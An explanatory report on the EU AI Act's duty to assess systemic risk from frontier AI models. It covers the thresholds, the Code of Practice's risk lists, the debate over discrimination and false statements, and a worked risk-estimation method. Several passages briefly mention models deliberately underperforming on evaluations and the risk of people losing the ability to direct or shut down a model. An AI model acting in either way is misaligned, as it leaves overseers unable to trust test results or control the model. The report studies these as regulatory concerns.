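# Systemic-risk assessment of frontier AI models: which societal, economic and environmental harms it must cover, and when it must be redone

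## What the duty is and who owes it

Under European Union law, the developer of a very capable AI model must assess how the model could harm society at large and reduce that danger, a duty known as systemic-risk assessment. The duty comes from the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. It has applied to companies that offer the most advanced models in the EU since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to enforce it with fines since 2 August 2026. Much of the Act deals with particular uses of AI, such as in policing or border control, but this duty applies to the model itself, before anyone knows every product that will run on it.

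EU lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 through a second regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the Omnibus did not change the definitions, classification rules and list of obligations on which the duty rests. It did change the rule on approving codes of practice, which affects the code that most of the large developers have signed.

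### Models, training and providers

A model is the trained core of an AI product. Under the Act, the product built around it, such as a chatbot with its interface and filters, is a system. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, until the model performs well on a body of data. Training a large language model starts with a pre-training run on a very large amount of text and other material. Further rounds of training, called post-training, then shape the model's behaviour and skills. Fine-tuning is additional training on a smaller body of data, often to specialise the model, by either the original developer or another company. A model version is a particular state of the model that a developer releases, often after more post-training.

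In the European Commission's text of the Act, *Article 3* defines a general-purpose AI model but not a model version. A general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", can competently do many distinct tasks, and fits into many different products. This definition gives developers nothing to measure, so the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rule of thumb. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. Training compute, the number of these operations, is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, and 10^23 is typical for a model with a billion parameters.

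The training-compute threshold is a rule of thumb, and what a model can do overrides it. A model that took 10^24 operations to train but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, while a model below the threshold is general-purpose if it can handle a wide range of tasks.

The duty falls on the provider, meaning the company or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. This applies whether or not the provider charges for the model, and wherever it has its headquarters. Placing on the market means making the model available in the EU for the first time. The Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines includes downloads, cloud services, access through a programming interface and integration into an app. It also includes purely internal use if that use is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU.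 A downstream modifier, a company that changes another provider's model, becomes a provider in its own right only if the change takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

### How a model enters the systemic-risk class

Most general-purpose models carry no systemic-risk duty. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning they match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Commission may also decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

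Compute is easier to measure than capability, which has to be judged against a frontier that keeps moving. The Act therefore presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 operations, a hundred times the guidelines' figure for general-purpose models. In *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lawmakers called compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". They included the compute used for everything a developer does to strengthen the model before deployment, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. They expected the threshold to change as algorithms and hardware improved, and the Commission must amend it when necessary. The figure was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

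Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will. The second trigger matters because developers plan large training runs in advance and may know well beforehand that a model will meet the condition.

A provider may contest the presumption when it notifies, by arguing that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, for instance because it does not match the most advanced models despite the compute used to train it. If the European Commission accepts the argument, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision. If the Commission rejects it, the provider has owed the duties since the model crossed the threshold.

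The Commission can also designate a model that its provider failed to notify, or one below the threshold that meets the criteria in an annex to the Act. Those criteria include the size and quality of the training data, the number of business and end users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can access. A provider can ask for reassessment no sooner than six months after the designation, and must give new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of the models in the class and keep it current, subject to trade secrets. Releasing a model as open source does not remove the duty to assess systemic risk. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation rules, but only if the model poses no systemic risk.

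### The four duties

A provider with a model in the class owes four things under paragraph 1 of the EU AI Act's *Article 55*:

- It must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods. These include adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm, and the provider must document that testing.
- It must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, together with their sources. The risks may stem from the model's development, from its release or from its use.
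- It must keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, along with possible corrective measures.
- It must adequately protect the model, and the physical infrastructure behind it, against cyberattack.

The core duty in Article 55 is to assess and mitigate systemic risk. Evaluations provide evidence of that risk before release, and incident reports provide it afterwards. Security keeps a thief from running the model without the provider's safeguards. But the article does not list the harms to assess, prescribe a method, or set an acceptable level of risk.

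What a provider must assess depends on the meaning of "systemic risk". Article 3 defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and point 65 of that article adds conditions for a risk to be systemic. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that the most advanced models have and weaker ones lack. It must have "a significant impact on the Union market", so a mishap at a single customer is too small. That impact may arise from the models' "reach", as when very many people and businesses use them, or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects", so a provider must consider harms before they happen. Those effects may be on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole", which is by far the broadest category. The risk must also be able to spread "at scale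 across the value chain", as when a flaw in one model turns up in every product that other companies have built on it. How strictly to read these conditions is disputed, partly because the definition mentions neither jobs nor the environment.

### The Act, the guidelines, the Code and the standards

Only the Act binds providers. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set out which models and companies the Commission considers the Act to cover. The Commission will base its enforcement on them, but only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

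*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), on the European Commission's website, is the main text on what a provider should do. Independent experts drafted it in a process open to companies, civil society and academics, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for providers of all general-purpose models. Its Safety and Security chapter (from here on, "the Code") is for providers of models with systemic risk, and it turns the four duties into concrete commitments. Signing is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, which brings together the EU's member states, have confirmed that the code of practice is adequate, so a signatory can show that it complies with the Act by adhering to it.

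Under Article 55 of the Act, providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards bodies adopt at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators assume it complies with the Act, but only as far as the standard covers the duties. CSET (2025), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, went further than the Act when it described this presumption as the reward for signing the Code.

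The Digital Omnibus also removed a way to give the Code more force. The original Act allowed the Commission to approve a code by implementing act, a form of secondary legislation, and so give it "general validity" throughout the EU. In July 2025 CSET still expected this to happen, but the amended *Article 56* no longer contains the power. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the obligations, taking the utmost account of the Board's opinion, and publishes the result. If the AI Office finds a code inadequate, the Commission can still set common rules of its own.

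A provider that has not signed the Code owes the same four duties. Article 55 requires it to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for assessment by the Commission, so the company has to explain why its own methods are good enough. The article sets no further test of adequacy. CSET expected the Code to signal how much depth and rigour the regulator would look for in other approaches, and without a harmonised standard it is hard to see what other yardstick the Commission would use.

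### Who has signed and how many are covered

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories of the full code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta declined to sign (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). The large Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list either.

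The list is a poor guide to who owes the duty. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) on the code, a company may sign the Safety and Security chapter even if it has no systemic-risk model and no plans for one. The company then specifies which of its models it will apply the chapter to. A company that is not on the list still owes the duty if it places a systemic-risk model on the EU market.

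The independent experts who chaired the drafting assumed that about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to the systemic-risk obligations. Their statement, which appears with the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, names OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025, as examples of covered models. The experts were uneasy about the compute threshold. Only a handful of models exceeded it when the Act passed, but they cited estimates that hundreds would within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold, to look at measures other than compute, or to give providers a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption.

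The figure of 5 to 15 was thus a drafting assumption, not a count, and with the threshold still at 10^25 the true number may be higher. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* (2026), the Commission wrote that most of the relevant providers had signed, but it gave no figure.

### Dates and fines

Providers have owed these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not use its enforcement powers for the first year. During that year, the AI Office promised to treat signatories that had not implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. That allowance ended on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now request information, request access to a model to evaluate it, require a provider to mitigate a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August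 2027 to comply.

The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed sum therefore matters only for providers with a turnover below €500 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings, hear the provider's response, and find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It can fine a provider solely for withholding information or refusing access to a model. When the Commission sets the amount, it must take into account any commitments the provider has made under a code of practice, which gives providers a further reason to sign one. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

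Article 55 does not settle which harms a provider covered by these rules must assess, or when it must repeat the assessment. The definition of systemic risk ranges from public health to society as a whole and does not specify a limit. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the Commission treats anything the original provider does to a model after the large pre-training run, including fine-tuning, as part of the same model's life and never as the creation of a new model. A provider can therefore release many versions without placing a new model on the market, and Article 55 has no rule for deciding which of them need a new assessment.

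## Which harms count as systemic

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) traces the concept from the bank runs of the 1930s to the crisis of 2008 and quotes a standard definition by Kaufman and Scott: the probability of "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts". When a single bank fails, its owners and creditors lose money. The failure becomes systemic if the banks that lent to it fail in turn, or if frightened depositors empty healthy banks. EU law on financial supervision has used a similar definition since 2010, a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy.

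The AI Act borrows the term "systemic risk" from finance but changes its meaning. In finance, the risk comes from the connections between institutions, so even a small institution can set off a collapse. Article 3 of the Act ties the risk to a single component, the model, by requiring it to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues object that this contradicts decades of research on how systems fail. It is also clear in finance which system might collapse, whereas the Act lists only interests that might be harmed, from public health to society as a whole. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, adds that financial systemic risk arises inside the network of banks and markets, while many harms from AI arise from the interaction between a model and society. The Act keeps one element of financial contagion, the condition that a risk can spread across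 the value chain.

### The Code's two tracks

The Code turns this definition into a procedure with two tracks. On one track are four specified systemic risks, which every signatory must assess for every model the Code covers. Appendix 1, in the copy of the Code that the Future of Life Institute hosts, describes them as follows:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: the model could enable attacks or accidents with such materials, for instance by making it much easier for a malicious actor to develop or acquire a weapon.
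- Loss of control: people could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: the model could enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation: the model could help someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of high-stakes decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

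The second track covers every other harm. The signatory lists the risks that could stem from its model and could be systemic, based on the five types of risk in the Act's definition: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It then analyses the nature and sources of each risk and decides which are systemic.

The Code gives examples that signatories must draw on when they compile the list. These include major accidents and risks to critical sectors or infrastructure, economic security and democratic processes. They also include risks to public mental health, the environment, non-human welfare, and the rights to freedom of expression and information, non-discrimination and privacy. Other examples are concentration of power and illegal, violent, hateful, radicalising or false content, including child sexual abuse material and intimate images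 made or shared without consent. Employment is not among the named examples, but economic security is broad enough to include it.

Signatories also have to take account of outside evidence, such as serious incidents and near misses with similar models, and relevant information from the AI Office or the Act's scientific panel. But they only have to consider the examples, and can conclude that a risk is not systemic. If they do, the Code does not require them to analyse that risk further or decide how much of it would be acceptable.

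A separate list in Appendix 1 covers the sources of systemic risk. It has 14 capabilities, 10 propensities (things a model tends to do) and 13 affordances and other circumstances, such as access to tools or the number of users. The propensities include discriminatory bias and "hallucination" (stating falsehoods as fact). A signatory should consider these as possible causes of a systemic risk, but being on the list does not make discrimination or false statements systemic risks.

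### The test for everything else

To be systemic, a risk on the second track needs three essential characteristics, which the drafters took directly from Article 3: specificity to high-impact capabilities, a significant impact on the Union market, and the ability to spread at scale across the value chain. Six contributing characteristics add weight:

- The risk grows with the model's capabilities, or may emerge only at the frontier.
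- The risk grows with the model's reach.
- The harm can happen fast, possibly faster than anyone can respond.
- The harm can set off other systemic risks or chain reactions.
- The harm is permanent, or takes extraordinary effort, money or time to undo.
- A small number of actors or events can cause disproportionate damage.

The fourth and fifth of these, cascading effects and irreversibility, bring back some of what the Act's definition left out. Hacker and colleagues compared definitions of systemic risk from finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems, and found that both features recur, along with large scale and collective harm that exceeds the sum of individual losses. In the Code, however, such features only count toward classifying a risk as systemic. A risk that could cascade through a whole economy is still excluded if it is not specific to high-impact capabilities.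 The Code does not specify how many contributing characteristics a risk must have or how to weigh them.

Most of the decisions on the second track therefore depend on two phrases from Article 3, and neither has a settled meaning.

### "Specific to the high-impact capabilities"

Hacker and colleagues set out three ways to read the requirement of specificity.

On the narrowest reading, a risk counts as systemic only if its whole category is unique to the most advanced models. Very little would qualify, because older models can already give some support to cyberattacks, disinformation campaigns and bioterrorism. This reading would exclude discrimination and, it seems, even some of the four risks that the Code specifies.

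On a second reading, a risk is specific if its level, meaning its probability and severity together, is significantly higher for the most advanced models than for weaker ones. Help with biological weapons is the clearest example. An older model may offer some, but if a frontier model gives an attacker much more, the risk is systemic. Only the increase counts, so if a frontier model and its predecessor of two years ago were equally useful to people who defraud pensioners, the risk of fraud would not be systemic, however great the losses.

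On the broadest reading, the most advanced models only need to have the capability behind the risk, and less advanced models can have it too. Writing text and generating images would both count. Large-scale discrimination and false statements could then easily qualify, since both arise from ordinary text generation.

The paper calls the generous reading preferable but concludes that the reading based on risk level prevails. That reading fits the Act's definition of risk and Recital 110, under which systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities. The paper also cites the Code, which lists capabilities such as cyber offence and not general skills such as writing, and the Commission's guidelines, which assume that only the most advanced models have high-impact capabilities. Article 51 supports the same reading because it ties high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and training compute,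 which would make little sense if the term covered what almost every model can do.

This is a strong argument from the text, but one detail of the Code fits it poorly. The Code lists "the risk increases with model capabilities" as a contributing characteristic and specificity as an essential one. If specificity meant only that the risk is higher at the frontier, the two entries would largely repeat each other. The drafters either meant something stricter or accepted the overlap.

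Specificity also makes the law's coverage depend on which models are currently the most advanced. When better models appear, an older one can drop out of that group even though people still use it in the same way, with the same dangers. Hacker and colleagues also point to serious harms from models well below the frontier, such as image models that people have used to "undress" photographs of real women and children. They propose that lawmakers define systemic risk by the harm alone and then decide separately which providers the duty applies to, for instance by compute, company size or release date. They consider sparing small companies a good reason to limit the duty, but not evidence that small models are harmless.

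### "A significant impact on the Union market"

The second phrase can be read to mean only an impact on economic or commercial interests. This narrow reading has some basis in the Act's origins. The EU adopted the Act under Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows it to harmonise national rules for the internal market, and modelled much of it on product-safety law. But the reading leads to odd results, because a model that degraded public debate or violated people's dignity on a vast scale might barely affect market data.

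On the broad reading, the Union market is created by law and fundamental rights are among the rules that constitute it, so serious damage to those rights also damages the market. Hacker and colleagues favour this reading. Article 3 refers to an impact on the market due to negative effects on, among other things, fundamental rights, and Article 1 makes protecting those rights one of the Act's aims. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, also rests on Article 114, yet its duty to assess systemic risks has no market condition. The legal basis therefore cannot have forced lawmakers to include one in the AI Act.

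The paper calls the broad reading "preferable" but does not claim that it has prevailed. It concedes that the wording is inconclusive, so a provider or a court could still insist on a separate market impact. It recommends that the Commission confirm the broad reading in guidelines or that lawmakers add a recital, and that the condition eventually be deleted.

The phrases "high-impact" and "significant impact" are also easy to confuse because they sound similar. "High-impact" describes the source of the risk, and "significant impact" describes its extent. Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP* summarises a paper by the legal researcher Theodoros Karathanasis, who criticises the use of both phrases in one definition. Karathanasis asks whether providers will exploit the ambiguity, for example by admitting that a risk is significant while denying that it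 is systemic.

### Applying the test to large-scale discrimination

Discrimination at scale means a model systematically treats people worse because of a characteristic such as ethnicity or sex, across a great many decisions. A biased model used to screen job applicants could do this in thousands of companies at once.

Bias easily meets the condition on spread, since other companies' products can inherit it from the model they are built on. It also easily meets the condition on market impact, even on the narrow reading. Hacker and colleagues note that bias in hiring keeps employers from the best candidates, and that bias in credit scoring or insurance pricing denies people access to capital for no economic reason.

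It is difficult to show that bias is specific to more advanced models, because the evidence on whether they are more biased is mixed. Research at Anthropic found that larger models show less of certain explicit biases after training on feedback from people or other models. A 2024 comparison of many models by Jeong and colleagues found that bias depends heavily on the model and the context, and that greater scale does not guarantee fairness. Implicit bias, which shows up in a model's associations rather than in openly prejudiced statements, seems to grow with size in the Llama and GPT families. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), a critique by the digital-rights group Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, reports that larger models understood African American English better but could be more prejudiced against its speakers.

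Hacker and colleagues nevertheless conclude that large-scale discrimination is a systemic risk. Besides citing evidence on implicit bias, they argue that the most advanced models are the most widely used and trusted, so the same bias does more damage. But Article 3 requires a systemic risk to be specific to capabilities, and wide use is a matter of reach, which the Code treats separately and only as a contributing characteristic. A provider could therefore accept these facts and still deny that the risk is specific to capabilities. The findings on implicit bias are better support because they concern the models themselves, but they cover only particular model families and are not all consistent.

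### Applying the test to false statements

False statements meet the specificity requirement even less well, because it calls for harms that increase as models improve, and better models tend to make fewer false statements. Hacker and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Chelli and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for its successor GPT-4, both now several generations old. A 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues found that products built for lawyers also hallucinate, at rates of 17% for a tool from LexisNexis and 33% for one from Thomson Reuters.

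The best argument for including false statements is that each one may do more harm when it comes from a more advanced model. Such a model writes more convincingly and may attach sources that look right but are not, so a reader is more likely to believe the falsehood and act on it. If every false statement were equally harmful, the drop from 40% to 29% between the two GPT models would cut the risk per answer by more than a quarter. For the risk to rise instead, the expected harm from each false statement would have to be about 1.4 times as great with the newer model. That is possible, but Hacker and colleagues do not measure it. They accept that the answer depends on the situation and see "a narrow road" to recognition at best.

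The market condition is a further obstacle. Some false statements have a clear economic cost, but a decline in trust or in the quality of public debate is hard to express in market terms, so whether it counts depends largely on the broad reading. Scale also matters. ChatGPT once falsely connected a Norwegian man with the murder of children, which gravely wronged him, but Hacker and colleagues would not call this systemic as long as such cases remain exceptional. The spread of plausible falsehoods through a whole society's information would be systemic under their framework, though perhaps not under the Act.

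If false statements are not specific enough to frontier models to count as systemic, other rules cover only some of them. Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage such errors, but many ordinary uses of chatbots are not high-risk. Hacker and colleagues also count environmental damage as systemic, which raises the same question of how far the harm is specific to frontier models.

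### How discrimination left the mandatory list

The first two drafts of the Code required every signatory to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination. The third draft removed it from the mandatory list, and it did not return.

| Version | Risks that every signatory must assess | Place of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Mandatory |
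| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; harmful manipulation; illegal discrimination; loss of human oversight | Mandatory |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Optional |
| Final Code, July 2025 | The same four | An example to consider |

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) covered only "large-scale illegal discrimination". CDT (2024) found both "large-scale" and "illegal" too narrow, because a scale threshold could sideline discrimination against small minorities, whom the right to non-discrimination exists to protect, and because it was unclear how anti-discrimination law applied to general-purpose AI models.

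The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) keeps both adjectives and narrows the entry further by excluding intentional misuse. It also lists the considerations behind its choice of risks. Some come from Article 3 and some from the nature of the harm, such as its speed and irreversibility. Others are practical: major international frameworks should recognise the risk, a model provider should be able to assess it meaningfully, and existing work should show that at least parts of it can be measured.

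The second draft described manipulation as a risk "specific to high-impact capabilities", which is the language of the Act, and discrimination as a risk from "model propensities". Because Article 3 mentions capabilities but not propensities, discrimination was the listed risk with the least support in the definition.

In March 2025, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) moved it to a second list, from which signatories were to select the risks that were "significant enough to warrant further assessment and mitigation". *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) reproduces this list, which also included privacy, child sexual abuse material, the environment, financial stability and democratic processes. The paper points out that the drafters had changed the list's label from "additional" to "optional",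 and that risk tiers, the measurable levels at which set safeguards become necessary, were now mandatory only for the four main risks.

The final Code is less permissive than the third draft. It drops the word "optional", requires signatories to run the identification process for all five types of risk, and adds public mental health and concentration of power to the list of examples. Hacker and colleagues call the result a compromise. But risks from the wider list must still pass the test of specificity, from which the four specified risks are exempt, so a signatory that reads the test strictly could assess much the same risks as under the third draft.

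### The dispute over fundamental rights

Critics say the outcome misreads the Act. CDT argues that a model is classed as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities, and that asking again whether each risk comes from those capabilities adds a hurdle lawmakers did not intend. Recital 110 lists harmful bias, discrimination and loss of privacy as examples of systemic risk. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, one of whom worked on the Act in the European Parliament, trace that passage to the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, an international code for developers of advanced AI. They also cite a public letter in which the Act's lead negotiators argued that a systemic risk can result simply from a model's wide adoption.

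Another argument rests on the Act's rules for serious incidents, which providers must report and which include infringements of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A provider may therefore have to report a harm that it never had to assess beforehand. CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter to the responsible Commission vice-president, protested against the "downgrading" of risks to fundamental rights and of risks from child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

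The drafters' stated reason, as CDT quotes it from the third draft, was that such risks are "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". CDT finds gaps in each of those laws. Most of the Act's protections for fundamental rights apply to high-risk systems, and a product built on a frontier model may not be one. Even for a high-risk system, the provider has to manage only those risks that it can reduce through the system's design or technical information, which may not include a bias in somebody else's model. Data-protection law can apply to models, but regulators decide case by case whether it does. The platform rules apply to a model only if its provider also runs a very large platform or search engine, or counts as a "gatekeeper" under competition rules for digital markets.

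The independent experts who chaired the drafting had a second reason, which follows from the Act's wording. Their statement on the final text, hosted by the Future of Life Institute, calls specificity to frontier capabilities the "core component" of the definition of systemic risk. They asked the Commission to declare in its enforcement priorities that the obligations apply only to risks specific to the frontier. A short list also kept the burden proportionate. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues report that a participant in a drafting workshop spoke of reducing demands on companies so that Europe would not miss out on innovation, though they themselves see a process "buckling under pressure from corporate interests".

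Some developers wanted an even shorter list. Hugging Face runs a large platform for sharing open models. Its comment on the third draft, *EU AI Act* (2025), accepted only cyber offence as concrete enough to measure and mitigate. The company argued that there was no scientific consensus on how a developer could prove it had been diligent about biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control. Large companies could produce tests loosely related to these risks, it said, but small and open developers could not. It proposed moving the three risks to the wider list until the next review of the Code. Its view that they were remote or unproven was based on the models of early 2025, which later models have far surpassed, but its point about measurement does not depend on how capable the models are.

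That point also weakens the defence that the drafters chose the risks on the final list mainly because providers can measure them. By that standard, discrimination would have had a good case for staying on the list, and a better one than loss of control, since researchers have compared bias across many models and sizes. The stricter reading of specificity explains the four listed risks better than measurability does. The text of the Act supports that reading, although Recital 110 suggests that lawmakers also had discrimination in mind.

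### Who decides

The definition is so open that the companies applying it must decide much of what it means, which is Carey's central criticism. Carey argues that lawmakers used systemic risk as a stand-in for their own uncertainty about what general-purpose models might do, and so made that uncertainty a permanent part of the law. The definition of high-impact capabilities is recursive, because it refers to whatever the most advanced models can do at the time. The compute threshold indicates which models are covered but not which harms to prevent. Carey expects providers and the drafters of the Code, who have to fill these gaps, to favour risks that they can quantify and model technically.

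Carey wrote while the Code was still in draft and used the demotion of fundamental rights in the third draft as an example. The final text partly addresses the criticism. Providers had a say in the drafting, but they must now consider the wider risks before setting them aside, and they have no discretion over the four specified risks. They still decide, in the first instance, whether anything outside the four is systemic.

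In a note in the European Commission's second draft, the AI Office observed that systemic risk must mean the same for all providers, including those that do not sign the Code, and suggested that parts of the risk list might belong in its own guidelines. The list stayed in the Code, so a provider that has not signed cannot treat either the four specified risks or the wider list as settled. It must apply Article 3 itself and defend the result to the Commission.

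## From a list of harms to a release decision

Once a signatory has identified a model's systemic risks, it has to work out how large each one is and whether it is low enough for release. The Code requires a full assessment before the model goes on the EU market, and another after certain later changes. Commitments 2 to 4 of the Code, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, contain eight steps:

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
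|---|---|---|
| Compile candidate risks | The five types of risk, incident records, information from the AI Office | The systemic risks to analyse |
| Write scenarios | Each identified risk | Accounts of how the harm could happen |
| Gather outside information | Research, market data, incident databases, interviews | Evidence that does not depend on the model |
| Test the model | The model, with and without its safeguards | Measurements of capabilities, propensities and effects |
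| Model the pathway to harm | The scenarios and the evidence so far | A chain of events from model to harm |
| Estimate the risk | The pathway, test results and incidents | Probability and severity, as figures or ratings |
| Compare with acceptance criteria | The estimates and test results, plus a safety margin | A finding that the risk is or is not acceptable |
| Decide | That finding | Release, mitigation or withholding |

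### Candidate risks and scenarios

If a harm is missing from the list, every later step leaves it out. Signatories compile their lists partly from records of past incidents, which are incomplete. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a review of where established methods do not fit advanced AI, notes that many incident databases rely on voluntary reports. They therefore favour events that attract attention over the most probable or severe ones, and they cannot include events that have never happened. Published catalogues of AI risks fill some gaps but can seem complete when they are not. The review also finds that many companies' frameworks focus on what a model can do and pay less attention to who will have access to it and which systems it will run in.

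A scenario describes how a risk could turn into harm: who or what sets events in motion, what the model contributes and who suffers. The Code leaves the number of scenarios and their level of detail to the signatory, as long as both are "appropriate".

In an invented example, a provider is about to release a model that is good at finding weaknesses in software. In one of the provider's scenarios, a criminal group uses the model to break into a computer network shared by a dozen hospitals, disables the backups and encrypts the patient records. The hospitals turn away ambulances and cancel operations for weeks. This scenario falls under cyber offence, one of the four specified risks.

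An attack on another organisation can also harm a hospital. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which a group as capable as Russia's Sandworm exploits an unknown flaw in the firewall of a regional electricity company. The attackers move from the office network to the control systems and open circuit breakers across the grid. Tens of thousands of customers lose power for hours or days, which in turn affects hospitals, telecoms and factories. A provider that considered only direct attacks on hospitals would miss this scenario.

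### Outside evidence and tests

The provider next gathers what the Code calls model-independent information, using methods from literature reviews to interviews with vulnerable groups. In the hospital example, it would want to know how often criminals attack hospitals, how many attempts fail and what an outage costs. Real cases show how the threat is changing. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recounts how a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations and extort them within a month in early 2025. By November, Anthropic had reported a Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign in which AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

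Good data on failed attacks and on losses are scarce. Murray and colleagues explain that attackers reveal little beyond their successes, and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputation. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that cybercrime causes about $500 billion in damage worldwide each year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The FBI received reports of only $16.6 billion in losses for 2024, though its figure is also narrower in scope.

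The provider then tests the model. Besides adversarial testing, it may use benchmarks and uplift studies, in which people attempt a task with and without the model. Testers must match the skills of the attackers in the scenario and guard against the model deliberately underperforming. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. It also requires independent outside evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or the provider searched early and found nobody qualified.

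A test can still understate what a model can do if it allows too few tokens (the small units of text that a model processes). Anterola and colleagues collected results from a simulated corporate network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. With a budget of 100 million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 16 steps on average and never finished the attack in ten attempts. Two months later, GPT-5.5 finished it in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in six of ten. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A provider that tests with a small token budget may therefore record a failure where an attacker with a larger one would succeed.

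Even a sound test measures a capability, not a risk, so risk modelling has to connect the two. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) noted that no cybersecurity benchmark linked particular scores to concrete threats, such as a model helping a professional hacker compromise critical infrastructure.

### From a pathway to an estimate

A risk model sets out the steps between a model's capabilities and the harm. For misuse, Anterola and colleagues use a simple formula:

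expected yearly harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

The contribution of AI is the result with AI minus the result without it. If an attack requires several steps, its probability of success is the product of each step's probability, given that the earlier steps succeeded. Having more routes to choose from raises the attacker's probability of success. With a 30% chance of getting in through a fraudulent email and an independent 20% chance through a software flaw, an attacker who tries both has a 44% chance, or 1 − (0.7 × 0.8).

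In the invented hospital example, a group makes one serious attempt every two years. It has to break in, spread through the network, disable the backups and encrypt the records. If each step has a 50% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds about 6% of the time, which gives a yearly probability of about 3%. To allow for uncertainty, the provider uses a range of 2 to 4% and puts the damage at EUR 0.5 to 2 billion. The expected yearly loss is then between EUR 10 million (2% of EUR 0.5 billion) and EUR 80 million (4% of EUR 2 billion).

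Doubling the probability to between 4 and 8% doubles the expected loss to between EUR 20 million and EUR 160 million. A small improvement at each step is enough to do this. If the model raises the chance of success at each of four steps from 50 to 60%, the chance that all four succeed roughly doubles, from about 6 to 13%. A provider could easily overlook a 10-point gain in each of four separate tests.

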